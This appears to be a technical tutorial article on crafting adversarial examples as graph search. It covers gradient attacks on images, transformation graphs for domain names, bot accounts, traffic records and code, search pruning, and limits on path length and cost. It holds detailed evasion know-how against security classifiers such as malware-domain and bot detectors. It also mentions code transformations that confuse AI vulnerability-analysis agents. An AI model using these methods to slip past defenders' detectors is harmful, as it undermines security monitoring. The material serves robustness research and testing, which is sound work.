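# Adversarial Examples as Graph Search: Sequences of Input Transformations, Beam and Depth-First Search, and Path-Length Limits

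## What an adversarial example is, and why finding one can be a search problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated rules, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output or an output of the attacker's choosing. Examples include a spam message reworded until it passes the filter and a photograph of a panda with faint noise added, which an image model labels "gibbon". The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates early demonstrations on simple spam filters to 2004, and an effective general method for making such inputs, based on calculus, to 2013. Most work since then has been on images. A smaller body of work studies inputs that change only in discrete steps, such as text, application forms and programs, and treats making an adversarial example as a search through a graph. Each input is a point, each allowed change is an arrow to another point,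 and the attacker looks for a route from the original to an input the model gets wrong.

### The model and the attacker

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. It computes a number for every label and returns the label with the largest number. When there are only two labels, one number $f(x)$ is enough, and the classifier returns one label if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold and the other otherwise. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, maps that number to a value between 0 and 1, which is the model's confidence.

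The loss measures how wrong the model is on an input whose correct label is $y$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct label, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a confidence of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to lower the loss over many examples. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

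An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label that the attacker chose beforehand. With only two labels, the two goals are the same.

What the attacker can see also matters. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. This is a strong assumption, and the main reason to make it, according to NIST, is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs, called queries, and read the replies. Some systems return confidence scores, while others return only the final label, which gives the attacker much less information. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the features but not the parameters. Queries cost money and attract notice, so much black-box research tries to use fewer of them. According to NIST, recent techniques typically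 need fewer than 1,000.

### Following the gradient on images

A digital image is already a list of numbers, and that makes attacking an image classifier a calculus problem. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Suppose the rules let every pixel value move by at most $\varepsilon$. In the standard notation, the perturbation $\delta$ has a max norm (its largest single entry, ignoring sign) of at most $\varepsilon$. For small changes the loss rises by roughly the sum of each $\delta_i$ times its slope, and that sum is greatest when every pixel value moves the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its slope:

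$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big), \qquad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs one backward pass through the network. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the target label in the loss and subtracts the step instead of adding it (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

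The panda example comes from the 2014 paper and uses $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. They explain the large effect of small changes using a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by no more than $\varepsilon$ can change the output by $\varepsilon m n$. Images have a very large $n$, so the output can change a lot even when $\varepsilon$ is small.

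A single step is crude because the slopes change along the way. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the image back into the permitted region if it has left. To check whether PGD gets stuck in poor spots, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points in the permitted region for each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They could not rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss, but at least on images, PGD seems to reliably reach about the highest loss that can be found by following slopes.

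There are now standard tests of this kind for images. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on RobustBench's public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The leaderboard tests each model with the same four attacks, which may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Entries that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from the leaderboard in March 2026 keep roughly 63 to 66%, but the attacks differ, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

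### Objects and feature vectors

Some malware finds its operators through domain names that an algorithm generates in bulk, and defenders train classifiers to tell those names from names that people chose. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) attacked such a classifier in *URET*, a paper on a general toolkit for testing models. The classifier takes the name as a string, computes 20 numbers from it and passes those to a small neural network. The string is the object, the 20 numbers are the feature vector, and computing the numbers from the string is feature extraction. An image and its feature vector are nearly the same thing, so the distinction rarely comes up with images.

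An invented detector with just two features is enough to show the trouble. Let it count the characters before ".com" and the vowels among them, so that lfjx.com becomes the vector (4, 0). Let its score be

$$f = 0.81 \times \text{length} - 1.79 \times \text{vowels} - 1.04,$$

which makes long names without vowels look machine-made. For lfjx.com the score is 2.20 and the detector is 90% confident, correctly, that an algorithm produced the name.

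The gradient attack moves the vector towards fewer characters and more vowels. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, it reaches (3.1, 0.9), where the confidence has dropped to 47% and the label flips. But no domain name has this vector, because the numbers of characters and vowels must be whole.

### Why the attack does not carry over

Part of the difficulty is that gradients exist only inside the model, from its output back to the feature vector. To extend them to the string, the attacker would need the derivative of "number of vowels" with respect to the letter f, which doesn't exist because letters are not quantities and a count jumps from one whole number to the next. Researchers can sometimes replace such a step with a smooth approximation and differentiate that, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that this works only if the approximation stays close to the real extraction function. For many files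 and strings, nobody has such an approximation.

Inputs other than images also mix types of feature. The same team tested classifiers of mortgage applications that used 13 features, and chose to modify seven, all of them categories such as age band, type of credit score and loan limit. Adding 0.1 to a pixel makes it slightly brighter, but there is no value a tenth of the way from one type of credit score to the next. An attack that changes every entry by the same small amount therefore doesn't work on these features.

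The biggest obstacle is that most feature vectors near a given one belong to no real object, which would be true even with a usable gradient and purely numeric features. In the toy case rounding helps, because (3.1, 0.9) rounds to (3, 1) and three-letter names with one vowel exist. With 20 features all computed from the same few letters, a rounded vector may not describe any string. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, treat this as the inverse feature-mapping problem, which is how to get from a wanted vector back to an object. Usually, some vectors have no matching object and others have several. For example, lfjx.com and lfjz.com both give (4, 0).

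Pierazzi and colleagues also proved two conditions that show why images are the easy case. The necessary condition is that an attack on real objects can exist only if an attack on feature vectors exists under the same domain's constraints. This becomes sufficient if, for every permitted change to the vector, the attacker has a valid change to the object that produces exactly that change. Someone editing an image more or less has this power, because each pixel can change independently of the rest. Someone editing a program lacks it, because one edit often requires others. Adding a library call to an Android app, for example, means adding the parameters and dependencies the call needs, and these alter other features in ways that can help or hurt the attack. The paper calls these side-effect features and stresses that the attacker generally can't determine their influence in advance. The toy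 detector shows a mild version of this problem. Inserting an "a" into lfjx adds the vowel indicated by the gradient but also lengthens the name, so the confidence falls only to 77%, whereas replacing the "f" with an "a" lowers it to 60%. A changed program must also still run and do what it did before, a condition the feature vector doesn't capture.

Eykholt and colleagues tested their search on 2,000 domain names. Their most successful version changed the strings directly, guided by the classifier's loss, and fooled the classifier in 85% of cases. They then computed target vectors with PGD and had the same search look for strings whose features moved towards those targets. The success rate fell to 56%, and the average time per name rose from 0.36 seconds to nearly 23 seconds. They suspect that no string could reach some of the targets. That is probably right, but the second run also capped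 how far each feature could move, which may explain some of the drop.

Gradients can also be useful outside images. Tables of numbers are a middle case, because a row is close to being its own feature vector. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) keeps the norm limit and also requires the changed row to satisfy its domain's rules on which features may change, what range and type each must have, and how they depend on one another. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses a version of PGD adapted to such rules, both alone and combined with a search method. *CaFA* (2025) lets an attack produce an invalid row and then repairs it, if necessary with a solver that looks for values satisfying all the rules, and reports more valid successes at lower cost than plain PGD. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks which ignore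 feasibility often yield unrealistic examples, and counted only 13 studies that dealt with all three kinds of constraint it examined. Repair is harder for strings, programs and files, since there may be no valid object near the vector.

### A graph with five nodes

The alternative is to change the object itself, one legal step at a time, and see how the model responds. Every intermediate result is then a real domain name or a working file, so the attacker doesn't have to turn altered features back into an object. But the attacker no longer has a formula for the best step, and often needs a sequence of steps. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) describes finding that sequence as a graph search.

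A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. In this use each node is an input, and each edge is one allowed change, leading from the input before it to the input after it. Five domain names, with the toy detector's verdicts, make a small one (the ".com" stays fixed):

| Node | Feature vector | Confidence that an algorithm made it | Edges lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| lfjx | (4, 0) | 90% | lajx, fjx, lfjz |
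| lajx | (4, 1) | 60% | ajx |
| fjx | (3, 0) | 80% | ajx |
| lfjz | (4, 0) | 90% | none |
| ajx | (3, 1) | 40% | none |

Only ajx is an adversarial example. Two paths, or sequences of edges, lead to it. One replaces the "f" with an "a" and then deletes the "l", and the other makes the same changes in reverse order. Each path has two edges, so a search limited to one change per name could not reach ajx.

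The branching factor is the number of edges leaving a node. For lfjx it is 3 in the table, but the table omits nearly all possible changes. If the attacker may insert, delete or replace any letter or digit, lfjx has 320 different neighbours, and there are more than 40 million ways to make three changes in a row, many of them ending at the same name. A search program therefore generates parts of the graph as it goes instead of building the whole graph first.

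Expanding a node means generating its neighbours, and the frontier is the set of nodes that the search has reached but not yet expanded. After the search expands lfjx, the frontier holds lajx, fjx and lfjz. If the search then expands lajx, it removes lajx from the frontier and adds ajx. The search ends when it checks ajx.

A search algorithm decides which frontier node to expand next and which nodes to discard. The pseudocode of Kulynych and colleagues keeps the frontier in a list ordered by score and always expands the best entry, so changing the scoring rule changes the algorithm. Capping the list's length also changes it, because the search then discards entries beyond the cap. Scoring all 320 neighbours of lfjx takes up to 320 queries before the search goes a step deeper. Looking at only a few and dropping the others takes fewer queries but can miss an adversarial example. For example,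 a search on the five names that kept only lfjz would stop there and report failure, although lfjx was two changes away from an adversarial example.

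## The graph: inputs as nodes, allowed changes as edges

Kulynych and colleagues call the graph of inputs and allowed changes a transformation graph. It is directed and weighted, which means that every edge points one way and has a cost:

$$G = (V, E, \omega), \qquad V \subseteq \mathbb{X}, \qquad \omega(x, x') > 0 .$$

Here $\mathbb{X}$ is the set of inputs the model accepts, and $V$ contains the ones the attacker is able to make. An edge in $E$ from $x$ to $x'$ has the cost $\omega(x, x')$, in any unit that adds up, such as edits, dollars or network packets. A path made up of the edges $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_k$ costs as much as all of them together:

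$$\omega(e_1) + \omega(e_2) + \dots + \omega(e_k) .$$

Several paths may lead to the same node, so $C_G(x, x')$ stands for the cost of the cheapest path from $x$ to $x'$.

The search starts at the original input and stops at a node that passes a goal test. The test includes a confidence level $l$, for attackers who want more than a bare change of label. With two labels and a target label $t$, a node $x'$ passes if

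$$\sigma(f(x')) > l \ \text{ when } t = 1, \qquad \sigma(f(x')) \le 1 - l \ \text{ when } t = 0 .$$

In the toy detector, let label 1 mean that an algorithm made the name, so the attacker wants label 0. With $l = 0.5$, the name ajx passes, because the detector's confidence of 40% is below 50%. With $l = 0.75$ the confidence has to fall to 25% or less, and none of the five names in the small graph passes. A larger graph would include laja, which has four letters, two vowels and a confidence of 20%, and is also two changes away from lfjx. (Setting $l$ to the detector's own threshold is supposed to ask for a change of label and nothing more. When $t = 0$ the formula does this only if the threshold is 50%, as it was in the paper's experiments.)

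The attacker's problem is then to find the cheapest node that passes the test and that some path reaches:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x' \in V} C_G(x, x') \quad \text{such that } x' \text{ passes the goal test and is reachable from } x .$$

The cost of reaching $x^*$ is the minimal adversarial cost. Only the goal test uses the model. The nodes, edges and costs stay the same regardless of which model is attacked or how much the attacker knows about it, so a tester can compare two models on the same graph.

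### Choosing the edges

Kulynych and colleagues built several quite different graphs. For a detector of automated Twitter accounts, they sorted each numeric feature into 20 buckets and represented it by 20 digits, all 0 except for a 1 marking the bucket. An edge moves one feature up or down by one bucket, or adds or removes one of six apps from the list of those the account used. The weight of an edge is the $L_1$ distance between the vectors at its two ends, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Every edge turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so every edge has weight 2, and the number of changes along a path is half its total weight.

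The cost of a path can differ from the $L_1$ distance between the original and final accounts. For example, moving a feature from bucket 3 to bucket 7 takes four edges and costs 8, but the two vectors are only 2 apart. The edges determine which intermediate accounts the attacker must pass through, so the graph can express costs that a distance between endpoints can't.

The team also built a version in which edges have prices. It took the prices from online services that charged about $2 for a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet, and it allowed the attacker to buy more of these but not to remove any. The edges therefore changed only four features and could only increase them. An adversarial example was reachable for 70% of the accounts.

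In a third graph, the nodes were records of encrypted web traffic, and a user made the changes to try to hide which site they had visited. Each edge added one dummy packet, incoming or outgoing, between two existing packets. No edges removed packets, because doing so would damage the page.

Eykholt and colleagues define the graph in URET more loosely. Its vertices are all possible inputs, and $E$ is a set of edge types, transformations that the user chooses or writes, such as "replace a character" or "change this category". The definition has no edge costs, and the toolkit normally limits the number of changes instead. The toolkit generates the graph only as the search explores it. For domain names of 3 to 63 characters, the paper's formula gives $37^{63} - 37^2$ vertices, or about $6 \times 10^{98}$.

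Kulynych and colleagues write that the attacker has to define the graph before running the attack. This is probably compatible with generating the graph during the search, because the attacker fixes only the rule for producing a node's neighbours in advance, and their pseudocode applies that rule only when it expands the node. Korf, Zhang and colleagues (2005), in *Frontier Search*, call this an implicit graph, defined by a starting point and a successor function instead of a list of all its edges.

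### What makes an edge valid

Some rules apply to a single value. For example, a count can't go below zero, and an account in the top bucket has no edge to a higher one. URET lets the user set such a limit on each value, such as a range for a decimal number or a maximum edit distance for a string (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that separate it from the original).

Other rules tie values together, as in Eykholt and colleagues' example of a vector whose third entry is the sum of the first two. The user writes a short function that recomputes the third entry after every change. Raising the first entry of (2, 5, 7) by one then leads to (3, 5, 8), and the search never visits the impossible vector (3, 5, 7).

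Dependencies between features are easy to miss when defining edges. Kulynych and colleagues dropped three features from the Twitter data, including the ratio of followers to friends, because they did not have the original tweets and couldn't work out how other changes would affect these features. But the data still has both a list of apps and a count of apps, and by the paper's description each edge alters only one feature. A path can therefore add an app to the list without changing the count. Similarly, a path can add tweets that nobody likes without lowering the average number of likes per tweet. Some edges also make an account younger, which an attacker could do only by switching to a newer account. So a few nodes may describe accounts the attacker could not have, although the graph was meant to exclude such inputs. The coarse buckets probably hide some of these problems, and the paper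 doesn't measure how much remains.

An attacker who edits the object itself avoids this trouble, because the feature extractor recomputes everything, but the object must still keep its function.

Checking that an edit preserves a program's behaviour can take a lot of work. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) allows only two kinds of edge, renaming a variable and adding dead code, which is code that has no effect. Both are safe without any analysis of what the program does. Swapping two statements is safe only if neither depends on the other, and checking that requires deeper analysis. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) uses 11 transformations. The attack in *NatGVD* (2025) parses a C or C++ program into a syntax tree, finds the places where a rule could apply, discards those where the edit would stop the program compiling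 or change its behaviour, and produces one changed program for each remaining place. A single rule therefore gives as many edges as there are safe places to apply it, so the branching factor varies between programs.

An edge must also be a large enough change to keep the program working. If one edge renamed a single occurrence of a variable, most of the intermediate programs would be broken, so *XOXO* (2025) treats replacing every occurrence of a name as one atomic change. Pierazzi and colleagues use much larger transformations in their work on Android apps. Each one copies a working piece of a harmless app into a malicious one, including the functions the piece calls and the statements that construct its parameters. Their attack only adds code, to avoid interfering with what the app already does.

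### A general list of constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues identified four kinds of constraint from attacks on images, text, PDF files and programs. They say anyone designing an attack on real objects should state which transformations are available, what meaning or function the object must keep, how it will look plausible to a person, and which automatic clean-up steps the change must survive.

Each available transformation is an edge type. In the paper's notation, $\mathbf{T} = T_n \circ \dots \circ T_1$ is a sequence of transformations, and $\mathbf{T}(z)$ is the object produced by applying that sequence to an object $z$.

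The paper uses tests to check that a change preserves a program's function, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. It counts two programs as equivalent, relative to a set of tests, if they behave the same way in every test. This is weaker than real equivalence, since the two may still behave differently on an untested input. The more recent *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) has the same limitation. It also checks its transformed programs against tests, and leaves for future work edits that are guaranteed by construction to preserve behaviour.

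Plausibility is harder to automate. An object is plausible if a person examining it would take it for an ordinary example of its kind, and researchers have often asked domain experts to judge this. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* instead measures the naturalness of code by cross-entropy, roughly how improbable the code is under a statistical model of ordinary code, and reports that its transformations did not make code less natural. This measure is useful for screening thousands of programs, but code with low cross-entropy can still look odd to a programmer.

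The last constraint is that preprocessing, such as compressing an image or stripping dead code from a program, should leave the finished object unchanged. If $A$ is a preprocessing step that the attacker expects, then $A(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z)$ should hold. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on this ground, because it added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares what the app needs, and a defender could detect and remove permissions that the app never used. Preprocessing can also map many nodes to one. If a filter deletes all dead code, programs that differ only in their dead code become the same input to the classifier, so a search that moves among them makes no progress.

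All four constraints apply to the finished object. URET is stricter and requires the input to be correct and functional after every transformation. This matters when one edit depends on another. Suppose one edit adds a function to a program and another adds a call to it. If the call is added first, the intermediate program may not compile, so a graph of working programs contains only the path that adds the function first. If each edit needs the other, neither order works, and the attacker has to combine them into one edge or give up on that result. In return, the attacker can query the model with a working object at every step and stop at any point.

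An edge can be valid and still change the correct answer. Kulynych and colleagues can argue that a bot account remains a bot account however its features change. This is less clear for mortgage applications, where changing the loan's duration or the type of credit score may produce an application that deserves a different decision. URET counts a changed prediction as a success, and the paper describes the results as correct "according to their definition", meaning the user's. A carelessly chosen set of transformations can therefore make a sound model look fragile.

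### Counting sequences and counting nodes

Kulynych and colleagues illustrate the size of the search problem with a simplified bot detector that uses two numbers, an account's age in days and its number of replies. Each node has four outgoing edges, because the attacker may raise or lower either number by one. Assuming at most 30 increments or decrements to any feature, they bound the number of nodes by $4^{30} = 2^{60}$, about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$. If expanding one node takes a nanosecond, expanding the whole graph would take 36 years.

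The paper's bound of $4^{30}$ counts sequences of 30 changes, with four choices at each step, rather than distinct accounts. Each feature can take 61 values (the original value and 30 on either side of it), so the two features give $61 \times 61 = 3{,}721$ accounts. The bound is true, but about 300 trillion times too large. If the limit is 30 changes in total, there are only 1,861 accounts.

| What the search handles separately | How many | Time at one per nanosecond |
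|---|---|---|
| Every sequence of 30 changes | $4^{30} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 36 years |
| Every such sequence that never undoes the change just made | $4 \times 3^{29} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{14}$ | about 3 days |
| Every account within 30 steps each way in both features | 3,721 | under 4 microseconds |

The example was meant to show that uniform-cost search, which always expands the lowest-cost node it has reached so far, can be impractically slow. But the paper's pseudocode records expanded nodes and revisits an account only if it finds a lower-cost path there, so it would finish searching this graph almost immediately. The general worry is still justified, because the full Twitter graph, as the paper describes it, has 11 bucketed features and six apps, which allows up to $20^{11} \times 2^6$ accounts, or roughly $1.3 \times 10^{16}$. At a nanosecond per account, an exhaustive search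 would take five months, and real expansions take much longer.

Most of the 30-step sequences are redundant because the changes commute. Adding a day and then a reply gives the same account as adding a reply and then a day. The attacker can arrange the 30 steps in 155,117,520 ways to reach the account with 15 more days and 15 more replies. Many other sequences contain steps that cancel out, since each change has an inverse, and about 2% of all 30-step sequences end at the original account.

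The mortgage classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues tested are a more realistic example. Their seven modifiable features have 7, 8, 6, 2, 2, 2 and 2 possible values. If an edge sets one feature to any other of its values, the branching factor is $6 + 7 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 22$, and there are $22 \times 22 = 484$ sequences of two changes. Of these, 22 return to the original application, and 92 change the same feature twice and reach an application that a single change could have reached. The other 370 change two different features, and since the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, they lead to 185 applications. Only $22 + 185 = 207$ other applications are therefore within two changes of the original. A sentence in which each word has its own list of substitutes has the same structure.

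Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. Korf and colleagues use "state" for a configuration of the problem and "node" for a state reached by a particular path, so one state can have many nodes. Kulynych and colleagues use "node" for the input itself. Work on code often starts from sequences. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) defines a $k$-adversary as one that finds the sequence of $k$ transformations with the highest loss, where each transformation is applied to the output of the one before. In *XOXO* each vertex is itself a sequence of transformations, which makes the graph an infinite tree. Both definitions are sound, but a search that follows them literally may test the same program many times, because different sequences can produce it.

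### Order, inverses and cycles

The result of a sequence of changes can depend on their order. For example, inserting an "a" at the front of lfjx and then deleting the first letter gives alfjx and then lfjx again. Deleting the first letter before inserting the "a" gives fjx and then afjx. The transformation graph needs no special rule for this, because the two sequences are paths that end at different nodes. An unordered set of edits would not be enough to determine the final name.

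An edit can also make a later one impossible. Suppose a program contains a statement that never runs, with a variable that appears nowhere else. One available edit deletes the statement and another renames the variable. Deleting the statement removes the variable, so the graph has a path that applies both edits only if the renaming comes first. A search program that works through a list of every possible edit to the original must therefore check at each node that the next edit still applies.

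Holte and Burch (2014), in *Automatic move pruning for single-agent search*, treat this formally for puzzles and planning problems. Every move in their notation has preconditions and effects. If earlier moves set a value to one constant and the next move requires a different one, the sequence is invalid, and their algorithm can detect this from the rules alone, before the search begins.

The direction of the edges determines whether a path can return to an earlier node. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* lists both inserting and deleting unexecuted statements among the common transformations of code. These changes undo each other, so a search that uses both can cycle. The traffic graph has no cycles because every edge makes the record longer, but it still has many paths to the same node. For example, ten dummy packets can be added at ten separate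 places in 3,628,800 different orders. Two different single changes can also lead to the same node, since adding an outgoing packet just before another outgoing packet leaves the same pattern of directions as adding it just after.

Inverses also matter because whoever receives the changed input may be able to undo an edit they recognise. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* considers a programmer who wants to keep AI agents from scanning code without permission. According to the paper, agents find it much harder to identify and remove transformations taken from real code repositories than fixed ones such as loop unrolling, which writes out the repeated steps of a loop. The paper suggests using randomness to make one-way transformations that no automated tool can reverse.

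### Recognising duplicates

Cycle pruning is the precaution that takes the least computation. As the textbook page *Pruning the Search Space* explains, the search avoids going in circles by discarding a path if its last node already appears earlier on that path. A search that follows one path at a time can do this with little extra computation. But cycle pruning doesn't catch transpositions, which are different paths to the same node. For example, the routes to ajx through lajx and through fjx each contain no repeated node, so cycle pruning keeps both.

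Catching transpositions requires duplicate detection, in which the search records every node it has reached and the cost of reaching it. If the search reaches a node again by a path with a lower cost, it updates the recorded cost and may have to expand the node again, because paths that continue through the node now have lower costs too. Otherwise, it ignores the new path. Korf and colleagues calculate how much duplicate detection reduces the search on a square grid with four neighbours per node, the same shape as the two-feature bot example. For a search that never steps straight back, the number of nodes generated grows like $r^2$ with the distance $r$ from the start, rather than like $3^r$ without duplicate detection.

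Detecting duplicates generally takes a lot of memory, because the search has to store the inputs it has already reached. In 2005 Korf and colleagues estimated that a best-first search, which keeps every node it generates, would fill a workstation's two gigabytes of memory in just over four minutes. Memory should rarely be a problem for an attacker who has to query a model at each node. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries needs to store only the 1,000 inputs tested, and each duplicate caught saves a query.

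When different inputs have the same feature vector, it is safer to reuse the model's score and keep both nodes than to merge them. The toy detector represents both lfjx and lfjz as (4, 0), so querying it about the second string gives the attacker no new information. Merging the nodes might be harmless for simple strings, but it is risky for programs. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that adding the same piece of code to two different objects can produce different side effects in their features. Two programs with identical vectors may therefore have neighbours with different vectors, and a search that discards one of the programs may lose the only route to an adversarial example.

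Another method needs no memory of past nodes. In the bot example, the attacker could change the account's age first and then the number of replies, each in only one direction, so that exactly one sequence leads to each account. Holte and Burch automate this idea, called move pruning, by looking for redundant sequences of moves. A sequence $B$ is redundant with a sequence $A$ if $A$'s total edge weight is no greater than $B$'s, $A$ is possible wherever $B$ is, and both lead to the same result. In the program with the unexecuted statement, "rename, then delete" is redundant with "delete" alone, so the search can skip the longer sequence.

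They report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude in a range of domains, but the method is easy to get wrong. After publishing their first version in 2011, they found that it sometimes removed every optimal path to the goal. They corrected it and proved the new version safe, though in general it is not safe when combined with duplicate detection. Adversarial search requires particular care with the condition that $A$ must be possible wherever $B$ is, because a rule that fixes the order of edits could keep "add the call, then the function" and discard the reverse, which is the only order in which the program works throughout.

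### Cases that need a different graph

The definition assumes that the edges leaving a node depend only on that node, but some rules also depend on earlier steps. In their domain-name experiment, Eykholt and colleagues allowed at most three changes, so whether a name can be changed again depends on how many changes have already been made, which can't be determined from the name alone. The usual remedy is to include the missing information in the node, in this case by pairing each name with the number of changes made so far. Then ajx after two changes is a different node from ajx after three. The graph becomes larger, but it fits the definition again. The same remedy works for costs that vary with past purchases, such as a discount after the first hundred likes.

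A different problem arises with attacks that transform an image only to calculate a gradient. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, want to fool models they can't inspect, so they compute gradients on a substitute model and hope that the result also works on the others. At each step their method applies randomly chosen operations, such as cropping, rotation or scaling, to copies of the current image. It averages the gradients from these copies, combines the average with gradients from earlier steps into a running direction $g_t$, and updates the image:

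$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, and the method clips pixel values to the permitted range. It then discards the transformed copies. The final image is not a cropped or rotated version of the original, although cropping and rotation influenced how its pixels changed.

Zhu and colleagues describe the choice of operations as a search for the best "trajectory", which resembles a graph search. Each node of the trajectory is a transformation, and each edge leads to the transformation for the next step. Choosing one of five operations at each of ten steps gives $5^{10}$ possible trajectories, or nearly 10 million. The order of operations also matters. In a small test against nine models, shuffling parts of the image was the best choice for a single step, but over two steps, starting with a crop did slightly better on average than starting with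 a shuffle.

However, the nodes of a trajectory are operations instead of inputs, so a trajectory is not a path in the transformation graph. The images $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ do form a path if the allowed change is "move each pixel value by at most $\alpha$", and the trajectory then determines how to choose the edges. Ten rotations in a trajectory therefore can't be counted as ten changes in the way that ten edits to a domain name can. Because $g_t$ includes earlier gradients, two runs could arrive at the same image and continue differently, so a search that merged duplicate images would also have to compare their stored gradients.

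## Limits on path length, distance and cost

With enough changes, almost any input can become one that gets a different label. A few edits turn lfjx.com into google.com, and the toy detector's confidence that an algorithm made the name falls to 18%. This is correct, because people chose the name google.com. A search for adversarial examples therefore needs a limit on how much it may change the input. Published attacks use several kinds of limit, and a search program has to handle some of them differently.

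### Six limits

The path-length limit, $k$, is the largest number of changes the search may apply in sequence. An input is within the limit if some path of at most $k$ edges leads to it from the original input. Eykholt and colleagues call this limit the transformation budget.

A norm limit ignores the path and compares its two ends:

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

Suppose the three entries of a vector change by 3, 0 and −4. The $L_0$ norm of this change is 2, the number of entries that changed. The $L_1$ norm is 7, the sum of the absolute changes. The $L_2$ norm is 5, the straight-line distance. The max norm is 4, the largest absolute change. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, which is the same count as $L_0$.

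Edit distance, the fewest character edits needed to turn one string into another, also compares only the first and last inputs on a path. It can be much smaller than the Hamming distance. For example, the names lfjx and fjxl differ in all four positions, but deleting the "l" and adding it at the end takes two edits.

A cost limit $\beta$ caps the sum of the edge costs along a path. An input $x'$ is within the limit if the minimum-cost path from $x$ to $x'$ has cost $C_G(x, x') \le \beta$. The remaining two limits stop the search after a fixed number of queries or seconds.

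| Limit | What it restricts | Can the search drop a path that exceeds it? |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | the permitted answers | yes |
| Norm | the permitted answers | not in general |
| Edit distance | the permitted answers | not in general |
| Summed cost | the permitted answers | yes, if every edge cost is positive |
| Queries | the searcher's effort | the whole search stops |
| Seconds | the searcher's effort | the whole search stops |

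Whether ajx.com is an adversarial example two changes from lfjx.com doesn't depend on how many queries a search is allowed. If an exhaustive search finds no adversarial example within three changes, none exists within that limit, but a search that stops after 1,000 queries may have missed one.

A path-length limit can define what the attacker is allowed to do, but it also reduces computation, since the search never expands a node at depth $k$. These two uses are easy to confuse. URET's example configuration for domain names has a separate setting for each. One allows at most three changes to a name, which defines the attack, and the other sets the search's maximum depth to three. (The configuration also lets deletions remove at most half of the original name.) A tester could therefore lower the search depth to save time without assuming a weaker attacker.

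Limits on search effort are hard to compare between experiments because one iteration can take many queries. Kulynych and colleagues limited their search for dummy packets to 5,000 iterations to save running time. The search succeeded on all 577 traffic records and never added more than 52 packets, so the limit probably had no effect. The average record had 1,750 packets and therefore nearly 3,500 outgoing edges, so scoring every edge would take nearly 3,500 queries in a single iteration.

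How much searching a time limit allows depends on the computer and the model. In the mortgage tests of Eykholt and colleagues, one search method had a limit of one second per application. Another method, which had no time limit, took an average of 0.01 seconds against a decision tree and 1.46 seconds against a random forest, which combines many trees. One second therefore allows roughly a hundred times as many queries against the single tree as against the forest.

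### How the limits relate

Suppose no edge moves the input by more than $s$ in some norm. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the ends of a path is at most the sum of its steps:

$$\|x_k - x_0\| \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} \|x_i - x_{i-1}\| \le ks .$$

If each change moves an input by at most $s$, then $k$ changes move it by at most $ks$, and an input at distance $D$ is at least $D/s$ changes away. Both limits follow from the triangle inequality. Kulynych and colleagues use the same inequality to prove that, if each edge has a cost equal to the distance it covers, the distance between two nodes never exceeds the cost of a path between them.

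The cost of a path can be far greater than the $L_1$ distance between its endpoints. In the Twitter graph, every edge costs 2, and an account can differ from the original by at most 2 in each of 11 features and 6 apps, for a maximum distance of 34. But moving all 11 features from the lowest bucket to the highest and changing all 6 apps takes 215 edges, which cost 430. A cost limit of 34 therefore allows only 17 edges, although an $L_1$ limit of 34 would exclude no account in the graph.

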